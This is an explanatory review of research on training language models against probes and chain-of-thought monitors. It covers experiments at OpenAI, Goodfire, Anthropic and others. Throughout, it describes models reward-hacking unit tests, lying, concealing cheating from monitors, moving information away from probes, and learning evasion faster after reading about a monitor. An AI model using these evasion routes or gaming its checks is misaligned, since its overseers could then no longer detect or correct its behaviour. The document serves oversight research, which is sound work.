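Today's language models have no such barrier. Reward adjusts the same parameters that compute the activations, so it can change both what the model does and what a probe detects. Byrnes therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for interpretability thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but considers that unlikely to be achieved.

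Even the brain-like version has a gap, which Byrnes acknowledged in a correction on 13 February. Suppose a system with separate beliefs and desires can already think of two deceptive plans, one that triggers a probe and one that doesn't. Reward can't directly create the second plan, but if the system happens to try that plan, reward will make the system more likely to repeat it. The system might also reach the second plan in small steps, if each step triggers the probe a little less.

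Byrnes doesn't think human social instincts are especially robust either. He suggests that many autistic adults found the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming as children and learned to avoid triggering such reactions. They still understand when someone is angry with them, but the knowledge no longer sets off the reaction. This is his own interpretation, and he expects some readers to dispute it. A probe could fail in a similar way if the information were still present in the system but no longer reached the part that is supposed to respond to it.

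One reader suggested giving language models a similar barrier through gradient routing, a technique that confines certain updates to chosen parameters. Rewards based on internal readings would then change only the parameters responsible for desires. The reader acknowledged that such parameters may not exist and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable. So far, Byrnes's condition is an argument about brains and a possible design for AI. Ordinary probes on language models don't meet it.

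### The case for doing the research

The DeepMind researcher's post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), argues more modestly that it would be a mistake not to find out whether training frontier models on their internals would do more good than harm. The researcher doesn't know the answer.

The main reason to use internals in training is that they might show why a model behaved well. A model may refrain from tampering with unit tests because it is trying to do the task or because it has detected that it is being monitored. Its output could be identical in both cases. If developers could reliably distinguish the two cases from the model's internals, they could reward the model only when it was trying to do the task.

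The author also sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, since both are proxies. Schoen's objection applies here, because a developer that trains on internals may have nothing left to check.

The DeepMind researcher answers that interpretability is a collection of tools, and that training might break some without affecting others. If a linear probe stopped working, a more complex probe might still work, as might an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The researcher also questioned how much there was to lose, writing in February 2026 that no existing lie detector had earned their trust. Two months later, Anthropic read Mythos Preview's internals and found a trick that did not appear in its chain of thought. That weakens the researcher's second point because, as in the earlier calculation about clean readings,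 more is lost when training spoils a more reliable tool.

How much training spoils a probe may depend on how the developer uses it. A developer could add the probe's output p to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and let training work backwards through the probe. For the simple probe described earlier, p = σ(w · h + b), calculus gives the effect of each activation on the output:

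∂p/∂h = p(1 − p) × w

Training can then push h in exactly the direction that lowers the probe's output, which is opposite to w. Suppose h has only two numbers and the probe reads the first. If the model moves the information from the first number to the second and its later layers adjust, the probe no longer detects the information and the model behaves as before.

In RL, the developer would instead subtract the probe's output from the reward. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (Arike, 2026) cites a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that the usual policy-gradient methods then put no direct pressure on the activations. In the formula given earlier, the probe changes only the size of R, while the gradients run through the token probabilities. At any given point in training, the model produces essentially the same activations each time it reads the same text, so two attempts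 can get different probe scores only if their text differs. Training can therefore favour one text over another, but it cannot favour better-hidden activations for the same text.

The model can still learn to write text that doesn't trigger the probe, as OpenAI's models did with a chain-of-thought monitor. Its activations may also change as a side effect of learning to write differently. One reader of the DeepMind researcher's post guessed that RL would be worse than working backwards through the probe, because a trick learned through RL might fool other probes too. The researcher replied that this was an empirical question.

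Another choice is whether to keep the probe fixed or retrain it as the model changes. Retraining it, for example every 100 steps, would probably make the penalty more effective, because the model couldn't escape by moving the information once. The DeepMind researcher worries more about retraining than about a fixed probe, because a model that has had to escape a long series of probes may learn to represent the information in a form no simple probe can find. A model that has escaped only one fixed probe may still be readable by a new one. A reader proposed also letting training work backwards through the construction of each new probe, so that the probe would follow any change. The author thought that would put more pressure on the model to become unreadable, but neither had tested it.

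The author expected little immediate danger from the research because frontier companies' training systems are so highly optimised that adding internal readings would be a "massive pain". A commenter disagreed and estimated that it would take a few days at most. The author conceded that subtracting a probe's score from the reward would be only fairly annoying, but still thought that companies would bother only if they expected a large gain. The author also noted that some reward models, which developers have used to score answers, are basically a probe on a network's last layer, and took this as a sign that the method was feasible and had not seriously harmed interpretability.

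### Goodfire's attempt to steer what a model learns

Goodfire wants to use interpretability throughout training. In a February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, complains that developers train a model, test it and then guess what to change. He wants them to see what a model would learn from each example and decide how much of that to keep.

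His illustration is a piece of text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Anthropic used to find labelled features in Mythos Preview, and gives each feature a score:

score of feature j = average over the text of aⱼ × (dⱼ · g)

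At each token, aⱼ is the feature's activity, dⱼ is its direction among the activations, and g is the gradient, which describes the change that training calls for. Training on the text would most alter the features with large scores. A developer could then ask in ordinary language for less pirate talk, and software would find the matching features and block those changes. McGrath also imagines a language model making these choices for every example, guided by a written set of principles.

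Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the training text still contains pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath says that other methods have held up in Goodfire's experiments so far, and he sums them up as "not fighting backprop". Backprop is the calculation that determines how training changes each parameter. The essay gives no measurements for these methods, so most of this programme is still a proposal.

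Goodfire has published results for a narrower method. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. Checking such claims takes a lot of work because a person, or another model with web access, has to look each one up. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of examples, then trained probes to predict its judgments from the activations of Gemma 3, a smaller open model with 12 billion parameters.

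One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's text, and another estimates whether each one is false. If a claim looks false, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. During RL, the reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Using the probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking everything with Gemini.

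The headline result was 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, but much of that came from correcting the text as Gemma wrote it. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

| Cause of the reduction | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| Training made the model hallucinate less | 10 |
| Corrections in the text made the model more careful afterwards | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fixed individual claims | 13 |
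| Still present | 42 |

The original Gemma, with the same monitoring but no RL, achieved a 31 per cent reduction. The trained model didn't get its 10 per cent by making fewer claims, since it averaged 63.4 per answer and the original averaged 63.6.

Prasad and colleagues also tried to stop the model from fooling the probes that set its reward. They ran these probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not directly affect the score. This partly resembles Byrnes's separation, because reward never alters the network that the probes read.

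The drawback of this protection is that the frozen copy shows how the original model would represent the text, not how the trained model does. This matters little for facts the original model already knew. But if training gave the model a new way to deceive, the frozen copy might represent the deceptive text as honest.

After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model, and the probes picked out successful corrections and retractions about as well as they had on the frozen copy. Goodfire called this "only a first data point" in *Features as Rewards*, its web article about the paper. The comparison used a single training run and concerned hallucinations, which a model usually has no reason to conceal. Gemini labelled the probes' examples and also judged the final results, so the experiment would miss any error that Gemini made consistently.

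An accurate probe can still make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they used the probe's output in the reward.

### The dispute over Goodfire's business

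The day after Goodfire announced a new round of funding, Benson (2026) asked in a LessWrong post, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, whether the company was managing the risks properly. McGrath had already acknowledged in his essay that training on interpretability is in tension with using it as a test. He suggested training with cheap tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and keeping more expensive ones for testing, such as activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model. A developer has to run the training tools constantly but needs the testing tools only occasionally.

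McGrath saw a limit to this division, because all interpretability tools may depend to some degree on superposition, the idea that networks store many concepts as overlapping directions in the same activations. If training changed how a model did that, the testing tools could fail along with the training tools. He wrote that all the proposed solutions were hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

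Critics worried more about who might buy Goodfire's results than about its own experiments. One asked where its investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from, if not from helping to train frontier models. The DeepMind researcher thought that would be a poor business, because the roughly five possible customers could reproduce the work themselves and would probably never pay more than $25 million for it. Companies that adapt open models seemed a more likely market, because there were more of them and they had less expertise.

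Goodfire has since started to serve a wider market. In July 2026 it announced a private beta of Silico, its platform for training models, with a demonstration that reproduced the hallucination method, which it had called a first data point in February. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* says that the platform costs businesses $1,000 a month per user, and that research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost seven figures. The launch doesn't show that any frontier company is training on internals, but customers with less expertise may be less able to test whether their probes still work. OpenAI's guidelines on graders wouldn't prevent such use, because they cover only written reasoning.

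### What it costs a model to hide

Prasad and colleagues' result might not carry over to deception, because a model gains more by hiding deception than by hiding a mistake. The danger of training on a probe depends on how strong the training pressure is and how much worse the model would do its task if it hid what the probe detects.

As in the earlier example, suppose that honest work on a task earns an average reward of 0.4 and cheating earns 1. The probe catches all open cheating, which then loses a penalty λ, and misses all hidden cheating. But hiding interferes with the model's thinking and lowers its reward by c. With invented values:

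| Penalty λ | Cost of hiding c | Honest work | Open cheating | Hidden cheating | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Hidden cheating |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Open cheating |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Hidden cheating |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Honest work |

Honest work gets the highest reward only if λ and c are both greater than 0.6, cheating's initial advantage. When hiding sacrifices little reward, a heavier penalty increases the pressure to conceal, as it did with a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

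A developer can also reduce the advantage of cheating. Hallucination is a favourable case because a model that doesn't know a fact can easily say so. Arike uses this to explain why Goodfire's probes held up while models in an experiment by Gupta and Jenner learned to evade the probe. Gupta and Jenner rewarded the outputs that the probe was supposed to detect, so honest behaviour could not earn a high reward. The DeepMind researcher makes the same argument about interventions that alter a model's internals during training. If the model has another good way to do the task, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than using that alternative.

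The first attempts in training also matter. Suppose a model makes 100 honest attempts and 100 cheating ones, and the probe catches 95 of the cheats. Only five of the 105 attempts that pass are cheats, so training initially reinforces mostly honest work. But if those five get higher rewards than the honest attempts, cheating will become more common.

The difficulty of hiding information from the tool is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that people's awareness of others' feelings is robust because they need it for so much else. Byrnes answered that a model could keep all the useful information while making it invisible to the tool. The estimate should therefore measure how hard it is for the model to move the information, rather than to do without it. If the tool is a simple probe that reads one direction among thousands, moving the information could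 be very easy.

Developers may be able to make evading a probe harder by penalizing a model for straying too far from the way it originally wrote. The original model would be unlikely to produce the convoluted excuses that evade a probe, so the penalty discourages them. Arike reports that Taufeeque and colleagues got honest models more often when they increased both this penalty and the probe's. Another of Byrnes's readers pointed to systems that learn by rewriting their own instructions in English, without changing the network's parameters. The model has to understand the instructions to follow them, which makes it harder to hide something there from a human reader. That protection could disappear if models became able to follow text that people can't understand.

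Arike therefore argues that developers should prefer training on probes to chain-of-thought monitors. A developer can hold back other probes, built from different data or attached to different layers, and can fit new ones after training. But if a penalty on the chain of thought drives part of the reasoning out of the text, no monitor that reads only the text will find it. People can also read the chain of thought directly, whereas they need tools to interpret activations. A probe penalty can change the text too, but Arike says the tricks researchers have seen so far were fairly easy to spot by reading it.

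That reverses the order Schoen proposed, in which internal states are the last check. Arike's own condition is that developers keep some measures for testing that are uncorrelated with the training signal. Two measures can be correlated because they have the same blind spots, or because training on one also makes the other worse. A developer can't assume that two tools are independent just because they work differently. Yudelson (2026) found in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* that training against a probe could weaken monitors that read text, and that training against those monitors could weaken probes.

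## Does training against a monitor teach a model to evade it?

Experiments have had mixed results. Some models became more honest when researchers trained them against a monitor, and some kept cheating where the monitor couldn't detect it. Several became more honest at first and later cheated undetected, so the result depended on when the researchers checked.

### OpenAI's experiments

The best-known evidence comes from the OpenAI paper behind the earlier example of skipped unit tests, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first measured how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor when no model is trained on the monitor's verdicts.

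Researchers watched OpenAI's most advanced model of the time during RL on programming tasks. It discovered two tricks that worked on almost every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that made the testing tool skip them. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find nearly every case afterwards with a text search. They compared two monitors against the search results. Both monitors were GPT-4o with a written prompt. One read only the model's actions and final output, and the other also read its reasoning.

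| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and CoT | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flags that were correct. The small difference in precision means little, because the text search covered only the two tricks, so a monitor got no credit for flagging any other kind of cheating. The CoT monitor also found rarer cheats, such as copying a reference solution left among the files. The researchers seldom noticed a cheat it had missed, but they hadn't searched systematically, so the 95 per cent applies only to two simple and very common tricks.

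The researchers ran the training experiment on a less advanced model, which could edit the tests although its instructions told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the model had left them but failed the original tests. When the reward depended only on passing, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and it said so in its reasoning. By the middle of training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every cheat.

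Baker and colleagues then changed the reward so that an attempt succeeded only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. Throughout training, this model wrote more genuine solutions than the unpenalized one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheats that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

The penalized model cheated less than the unpenalized one, but a developer would have missed the cheating it did. The unpenalized model's reasoning would have led an engineer straight to the fault in the task.

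A further test suggests roughly when the change happened. The researchers let each model attempt a task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions this way, with no more accepted cheats than the unpenalized model. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted cheats began to rise quickly, while the unpenalized model's stayed low. Screening had its own drawback, because midway through training the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalized model's attempts. A developer who could see when accepted cheats began to rise could stop training just before then and keep the improvement. The researchers could see this because they had built tasks with a known way to cheat, and they doubted that anyone would have such a measure for the whole range of tasks in a frontier run.

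Their monitor didn't see the model's edits. They acknowledged that cheats this simple would not get past a monitor that also read the model's actions, and that a more complicated cheat might be hard to carry out without planning it in writing. They expected complicated cheats to become easier as models got better at working without written reasoning.

### Why the improvement can come first

The same sequence has since appeared in a much smaller model. In 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on basic Python problems. The model was shown two tests for each problem and earned the task reward by passing them. A third, hidden test checked whether the program worked or only gave the expected answers to the other two. A copy of the original model served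 as the monitor. It read the reasoning, and its approval added to the reward. Cheating fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned, and the monitor no longer detected it.

A trend can reverse like this without any change in the reward. As an invented example, suppose that the penalty has almost eliminated open cheating, but the model still produces one hidden cheat for every 1,000 honest attempts. Hidden cheats earn slightly more reward on average, so each training step raises their ratio to honest attempts by 2 per cent. After 200 steps there are about 5 hidden cheats for every 100 honest attempts, which is easy to overlook. After 400 steps there are about 275. A short trial can therefore appear successful even though hidden cheating is already increasing.

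Models can learn to evade a monitor even when they could earn the reward honestly. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* describes open models trained on both a task reward and a monitor's approval. The models could succeed honestly in one task, which again used basic Python problems, but could earn the reward in another only by cheating. They learned to conceal their cheating in both. To prevent this, an honest solution has to be within the model's ability and earn about as much reward as the hidden cheat.

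The same experiments support keeping a second signal out of training. Probes reading the activations behind the reasoning still caught most of the cheating after the text monitor had failed. The reward included the text monitor but not the probes, so this doesn't show that probes would still work after a model was trained against them. Other studies have found that models can learn to evade an activation probe when trained against it.

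### When a penalty conflicts with the task

Rewards on the chain of thought don't always make it less informative. One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that the chain of thought becomes less informative when the text the reward favours can't truthfully describe the work that earns the task reward. On this account, when cheating is the best way to pass, a penalty for mentioning cheating trains the model to cheat without saying so.

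Other rewards for reasoning do not conflict with the reward for the answer. A developer could require every line of reasoning to start with a number, and the model could still write "3. I will edit the test". Penalizing wrong steps in a calculation may even help, because correcting them also leads to a better answer. Tests so far support this explanation, since monitors lost accuracy only when the two rewards conflicted. Conflicting rewards also took more training to satisfy, which may be why some experiments ended without finding any concealment.

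The conflict does less damage if the model has to write out its reasoning to do the task. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes an experiment in which a monitor looked for signs that a model was also working on a problem from a second subject. Researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro to avoid detection, but on hard problems neither could do so without a significant loss of accuracy. In the terms used earlier, the cost of hiding, c, was high. However, the models were only instructed to hide, not trained to, and both are now old. OpenAI's 2026 finding that its Astra models could evade CoT monitors under adversarial conditions suggests that c has fallen, at least for tasks that need little reasoning.

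A model may also learn to hide its cheating sooner if it already knows about the monitor. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on invented documents describing a monitor that reads chains of thought, what it flags and what happens to a model it catches. They then trained this model by RL on programming problems with a loophole, with a penalty of 0.5 when a monitor found reasoning about rewriting the tests. The penalty taught both the informed models and the comparison models to cheat undetected. Over 150 steps and five repeats, the informed models learned this about 40 per cent faster than comparison models that had started at similar rates.

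The documents had an effect even without RL. The researchers had already taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. When a defect existed, undetected deception rose from 3.1 per cent of cases to 50.9 per cent after the model read about the monitor. In a harder task, the model had to compose a complete command for stealing credentials. Detection fell by only 7.4 per cent on the turns where it wrote the command, compared with 22.5 per cent on the other turns, where it could stop mentioning the theft. Reasoning that the model needed for the misconduct was harder to leave out.

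Haskins and colleagues also measured how well eight models could reshape their reasoning on request, such as by writing it all in the third person. The models that were better at this also tended to be better at hiding, with a correlation of 0.8. Eight models are a small sample, and the fine-tuning exposed them to far more text about monitoring than ordinary training would. The researchers treat the result as evidence that such hiding can happen, not that it is likely in today's models.

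### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues found that models learned to conceal cheating even when training included no penalty for it. In one task, the scoring program mistakenly accepted any negative number as the answer to a difficult maths problem. In another, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and the program checked only that the result compiled, so an empty statement could pass. When trained on the task reward alone, the models learned to write reasoning that looked like a genuine attempt and then submit an answer that exploited the flaw, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the monitor's approval to the reward made the concealment worse but slowed the growth of cheating.

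They concluded that leaving the chain of thought alone may not preserve it, and proposed training it to stay informative. Their measure is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the task, Z the reasoning and O the output. It tells how much the reasoning helps to predict the output for someone who already knows the task. To estimate it, they had the model attempt each task 16 times and gave each attempt a score:

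score = log P(output | its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | reasoning) over all 16 attempts]

P is the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and an average probability of 0.2 after the reasoning from all 16 attempts. The score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the answer is equally probable after the reasoning from any of the 16, its own reasoning hasn't helped to predict it, and the score is 0. In practice, the score was also divided by the length of the output and then capped. A model that writes an ordinary solution in its reasoning and then submits an unrelated exploit gets little of this bonus, and nobody has to label the exploit as cheating.

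When they added the bonus to the task reward and the monitor's approval, cheating disappeared in the Python task and never became common in the maths task. In the Lean task it fell substantially but continued. The monitor's final accuracy in the Python and maths tasks was close to that of a model rewarded directly whenever the monitor was right, which requires the correct labels.

The bonus also repaired some earlier damage to monitoring. The researchers took a Python model that had already learned to cheat undetected and trained it with the bonus and a restraint on how much its outputs could change, without the other rewards. The monitor's accuracy recovered to about 79 per cent, its level before any RL. In a separate test, they shortened the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b from a median of 886 tokens to 256, which reduced its monitorability score from 0.92 to 0.80. Training with the bonus raised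 the score to 0.90 but also increased the median length to 598 tokens.

The mathematics explains why this can't be a complete solution. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the output cheats. Then:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right measures the information the monitor needs. Reasoning can raise the second term instead, by revealing details of the output unrelated to cheating. The first term also limits accuracy. Even an ideal monitor can improve on the accuracy of one that sees only the task by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If that information is 0.02, measured in natural logarithms, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

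Another weakness is that the model makes the predictions used to score its own reasoning, so it could earn the bonus with text that it understands but a human reader does not. The researchers found anecdotal signs of this. It was also hard to train on the bonus without the model exploiting the estimate.

Mowshowitz's rule would forbid the method, since it trains on the reasoning. The method also weakens one possible warning sign, the information measure. In the Python task without the bonus, this measure and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84. With the bonus, the correlation was 0.19. Some of that drop is harmless, because the monitor stayed accurate and there was less decline to track. But a developer that rewards the measure can no longer treat a high value as independent evidence that the monitor works.

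### Lie detectors in preference training

Preference training, another kind of training, provides some of the clearest evidence that the outcome depends on conditions a developer can control. Labellers compare two responses, and the model learns to produce responses like the ones they prefer. If labellers sometimes prefer a plausible lie, the model learns to lie.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave the labellers a lie detector. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. The detector was a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used it only to help label the training data. They simulated the labellers by assigning fixed values of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught.

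If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, and the model can't tell which ones, the average value of lying is:

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

Honesty earns more reward on average whenever d is above one third, so a model that learned only the average risk of lying should become honest even with a mediocre detector. GRPO is an RL method in which the model writes several responses to each question and learns from their relative rewards. But when the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of the lies, more than 85 per cent of the GRPO-trained model's responses were deceptive. The model had evidently learned which lies the detector would miss. DPO, the other method, learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so the model never tries out responses of its own. The table shows three of the trained models.

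| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Trained model's responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO kept deception below 25 per cent across realistic detectors. With fewer chances to explore, the model learned roughly how often labellers preferred lies, but apparently not how to tailor a lie to the detector.

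GRPO training includes a penalty for straying from the way the starting model wrote, and the strength of this penalty also affected the results. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of responses, while a strong one almost eliminated lying. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

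The detector was still somewhat useful after the model learned to evade it. Nearly all of the responses in the second row of the table scored below the threshold used to flag responses during labelling, but many scored well above honest responses. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, with more false alarms. The detector read the activations of the original model, not the trained one, so the experiment shows how a model learns to write text that passes a fixed probe. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can hide a lie in its own activations.

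In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the method to much larger models, testing Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of the lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of responses in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest.

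The direction is encouraging, but 14 per cent is still a lot. If a model lied in every response, and its lies were like those in the data, that detector would miss only 1 per cent of them, so even the largest model must have shifted towards lies the detector was bad at catching. The result also doesn't cover reasoning models. Every lie in the data contradicted something in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would have done better than the probe.

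The detectors also worked poorly on datasets they had not been trained on. When set to catch 90 per cent of lies, a detector trained on matching data flagged 0.3 per cent of honest Llama responses. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7 and 14 per cent, and one of them flagged between 43 and 67 per cent of honest responses from the Qwen family. A developer could lower the flagging threshold until the detector caught enough lies, but would then have to review many honest responses.

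### From small experiments to frontier runs

The amount of training has the clearest effect, because the same reward produced improvement early and concealment later in both the OpenAI model and the small Qwen model. A better monitor postpones this change or prevents it by leaving the model fewer successful cheats to learn from. What the monitor reads matters as much as its error rate, since OpenAI's penalized model could hide from a monitor that read its reasoning while leaving an edited test plainly visible.

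The effect of the penalty's size is less clear. OpenAI tested only one rule, which failed any flagged attempt. The theory in earlier sections suggests that a heavier penalty helps when hiding is hard and does harm when it is easy, but testing this would require experiments that vary the penalty and the difficulty of hiding separately. The effect also depends on whether the model can succeed honestly, which varies from task to task within a single training run. The same reward could therefore improve a model's conduct on problems it can solve honestly and teach it concealment on those it can't.

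The specific thresholds are unlikely to hold for a frontier model. The 400 steps in the Python task depended partly on the researchers first fine-tuning the model on examples of cheating, so that it would explore both kinds of solution. In the maths task, they put hints in the model's instructions. These experiments show what training can reinforce once cheating appears, but they don't indicate how often it will appear. OpenAI's frontier model, though, found its two tricks without such help.

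Greater scale could push the result either way. Simple probes can read the internal states of larger models more accurately, which favours the developer. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to find a detector's gaps. They also note that developers of reasoning models are using less and less of the restraint that kept Cundy and Gleave's own models honest. Frontier training runs also give a model far more attempts to come across a hidden cheat.

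OpenAI measured 95 per cent detection on a frontier model it had not trained against the monitor, and the collapse to nearly zero on a different, weaker model that it had. The researchers knew about the collapse only because they could restore the original tests and run them again. Much of what frontier models now do has no equivalent check, so a developer could get the early improvement, continue training and have no way to tell when that improvement ended.

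## Can a signal really be kept out of training?

To hold back the chain of thought, a developer has to keep it away from everything that sets the reward. A frontier training run uses many task environments, each with code that scores the model's attempts. If the code in one environment gives its grader the whole transcript instead of just the final answer, the reasoning affects the reward there, whatever the company's policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that this had happened while training several of their models.

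### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists two exceptions to the company's practice of not training on reasoning or activations. The larger was a technical error that let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of RL episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached a preference model, which scores text by how well people would like it and could have rewarded reasoning for being pleasant to read.

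The other exception came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. Some of the examples were based on earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that chose among them could read the chain of thought.

The technical error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says this was at least the second independent accident of its kind. A previous error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the small error, and might then have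 caught the large one before training Mythos Preview.

Redwood guessed that many groups had been building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It also noted that Anthropic's argument that the model was safe relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a priority. Anthropic wrote that its errors posed no significant risk at this level of capability, but that more capable models would need more rigour.

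Anthropic doesn't know how much the exposure changed the model's reasoning. In one test, it replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that the model wasn't using a private code, but the model could still have learned to leave things out. Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task to complete without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 per cent for this one. The exposure may have contributed to that increase, but so may the model's greater general ability.

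### How developers score monitorability

To find out whether an exposure has done damage, a developer needs a way to measure monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. There are three kinds of test:

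- An intervention test changes something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs particular theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test asks about something that researchers can measure in the result, such as whether a program cheats.

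The score is called g-mean², and its simplest form is:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest attempts scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and flagging at random by coin toss scores 0.25.

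Intervention tests need a correction because a model may give the hinted answer without having used the hint. Suppose it gives that answer 60 per cent of the time with the hint and 15 per cent without. The hint accounts for (60 − 15) / 60, or 75 per cent, of the hinted answers, and the monitor only has to flag that share. If the monitor flags 60 per cent of all hinted answers, its corrected true positive rate is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

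Researchers also drop problems where the hint made no difference. They use one set of responses to choose the problems and another to calculate the score. With a single set, they would tend to keep problems where, by chance, the hint only seemed to matter.

OpenAI has released many of the datasets and the code, and has added scores to the system cards of older models, including o3 and GPT-5. Other developers have started to use the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size that shows its full reasoning. The two matched on the process tests and on one test of cheating. A comparison like this can show that one model is harder to monitor than another, but not whether training has made either model harder to monitor. To learn that, a developer has to score the same model at several points in its training.

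### OpenAI's exposure

Redwood's post on Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had also seen the chain of thought during the training of several models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The company found the problem by scanning past runs with a system it had built to detect training on the reasoning automatically, and it can use the same system to catch new cases.

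Redwood staff read an early draft of OpenAI's account and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm.

OpenAI's first argument was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. OpenAI's second argument was that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning model.

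Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. A large effect would probably have shown up in one of the two measurements. But a small effect on the graders could matter over a very long training run, and it might change something that the monitorability score doesn't measure.

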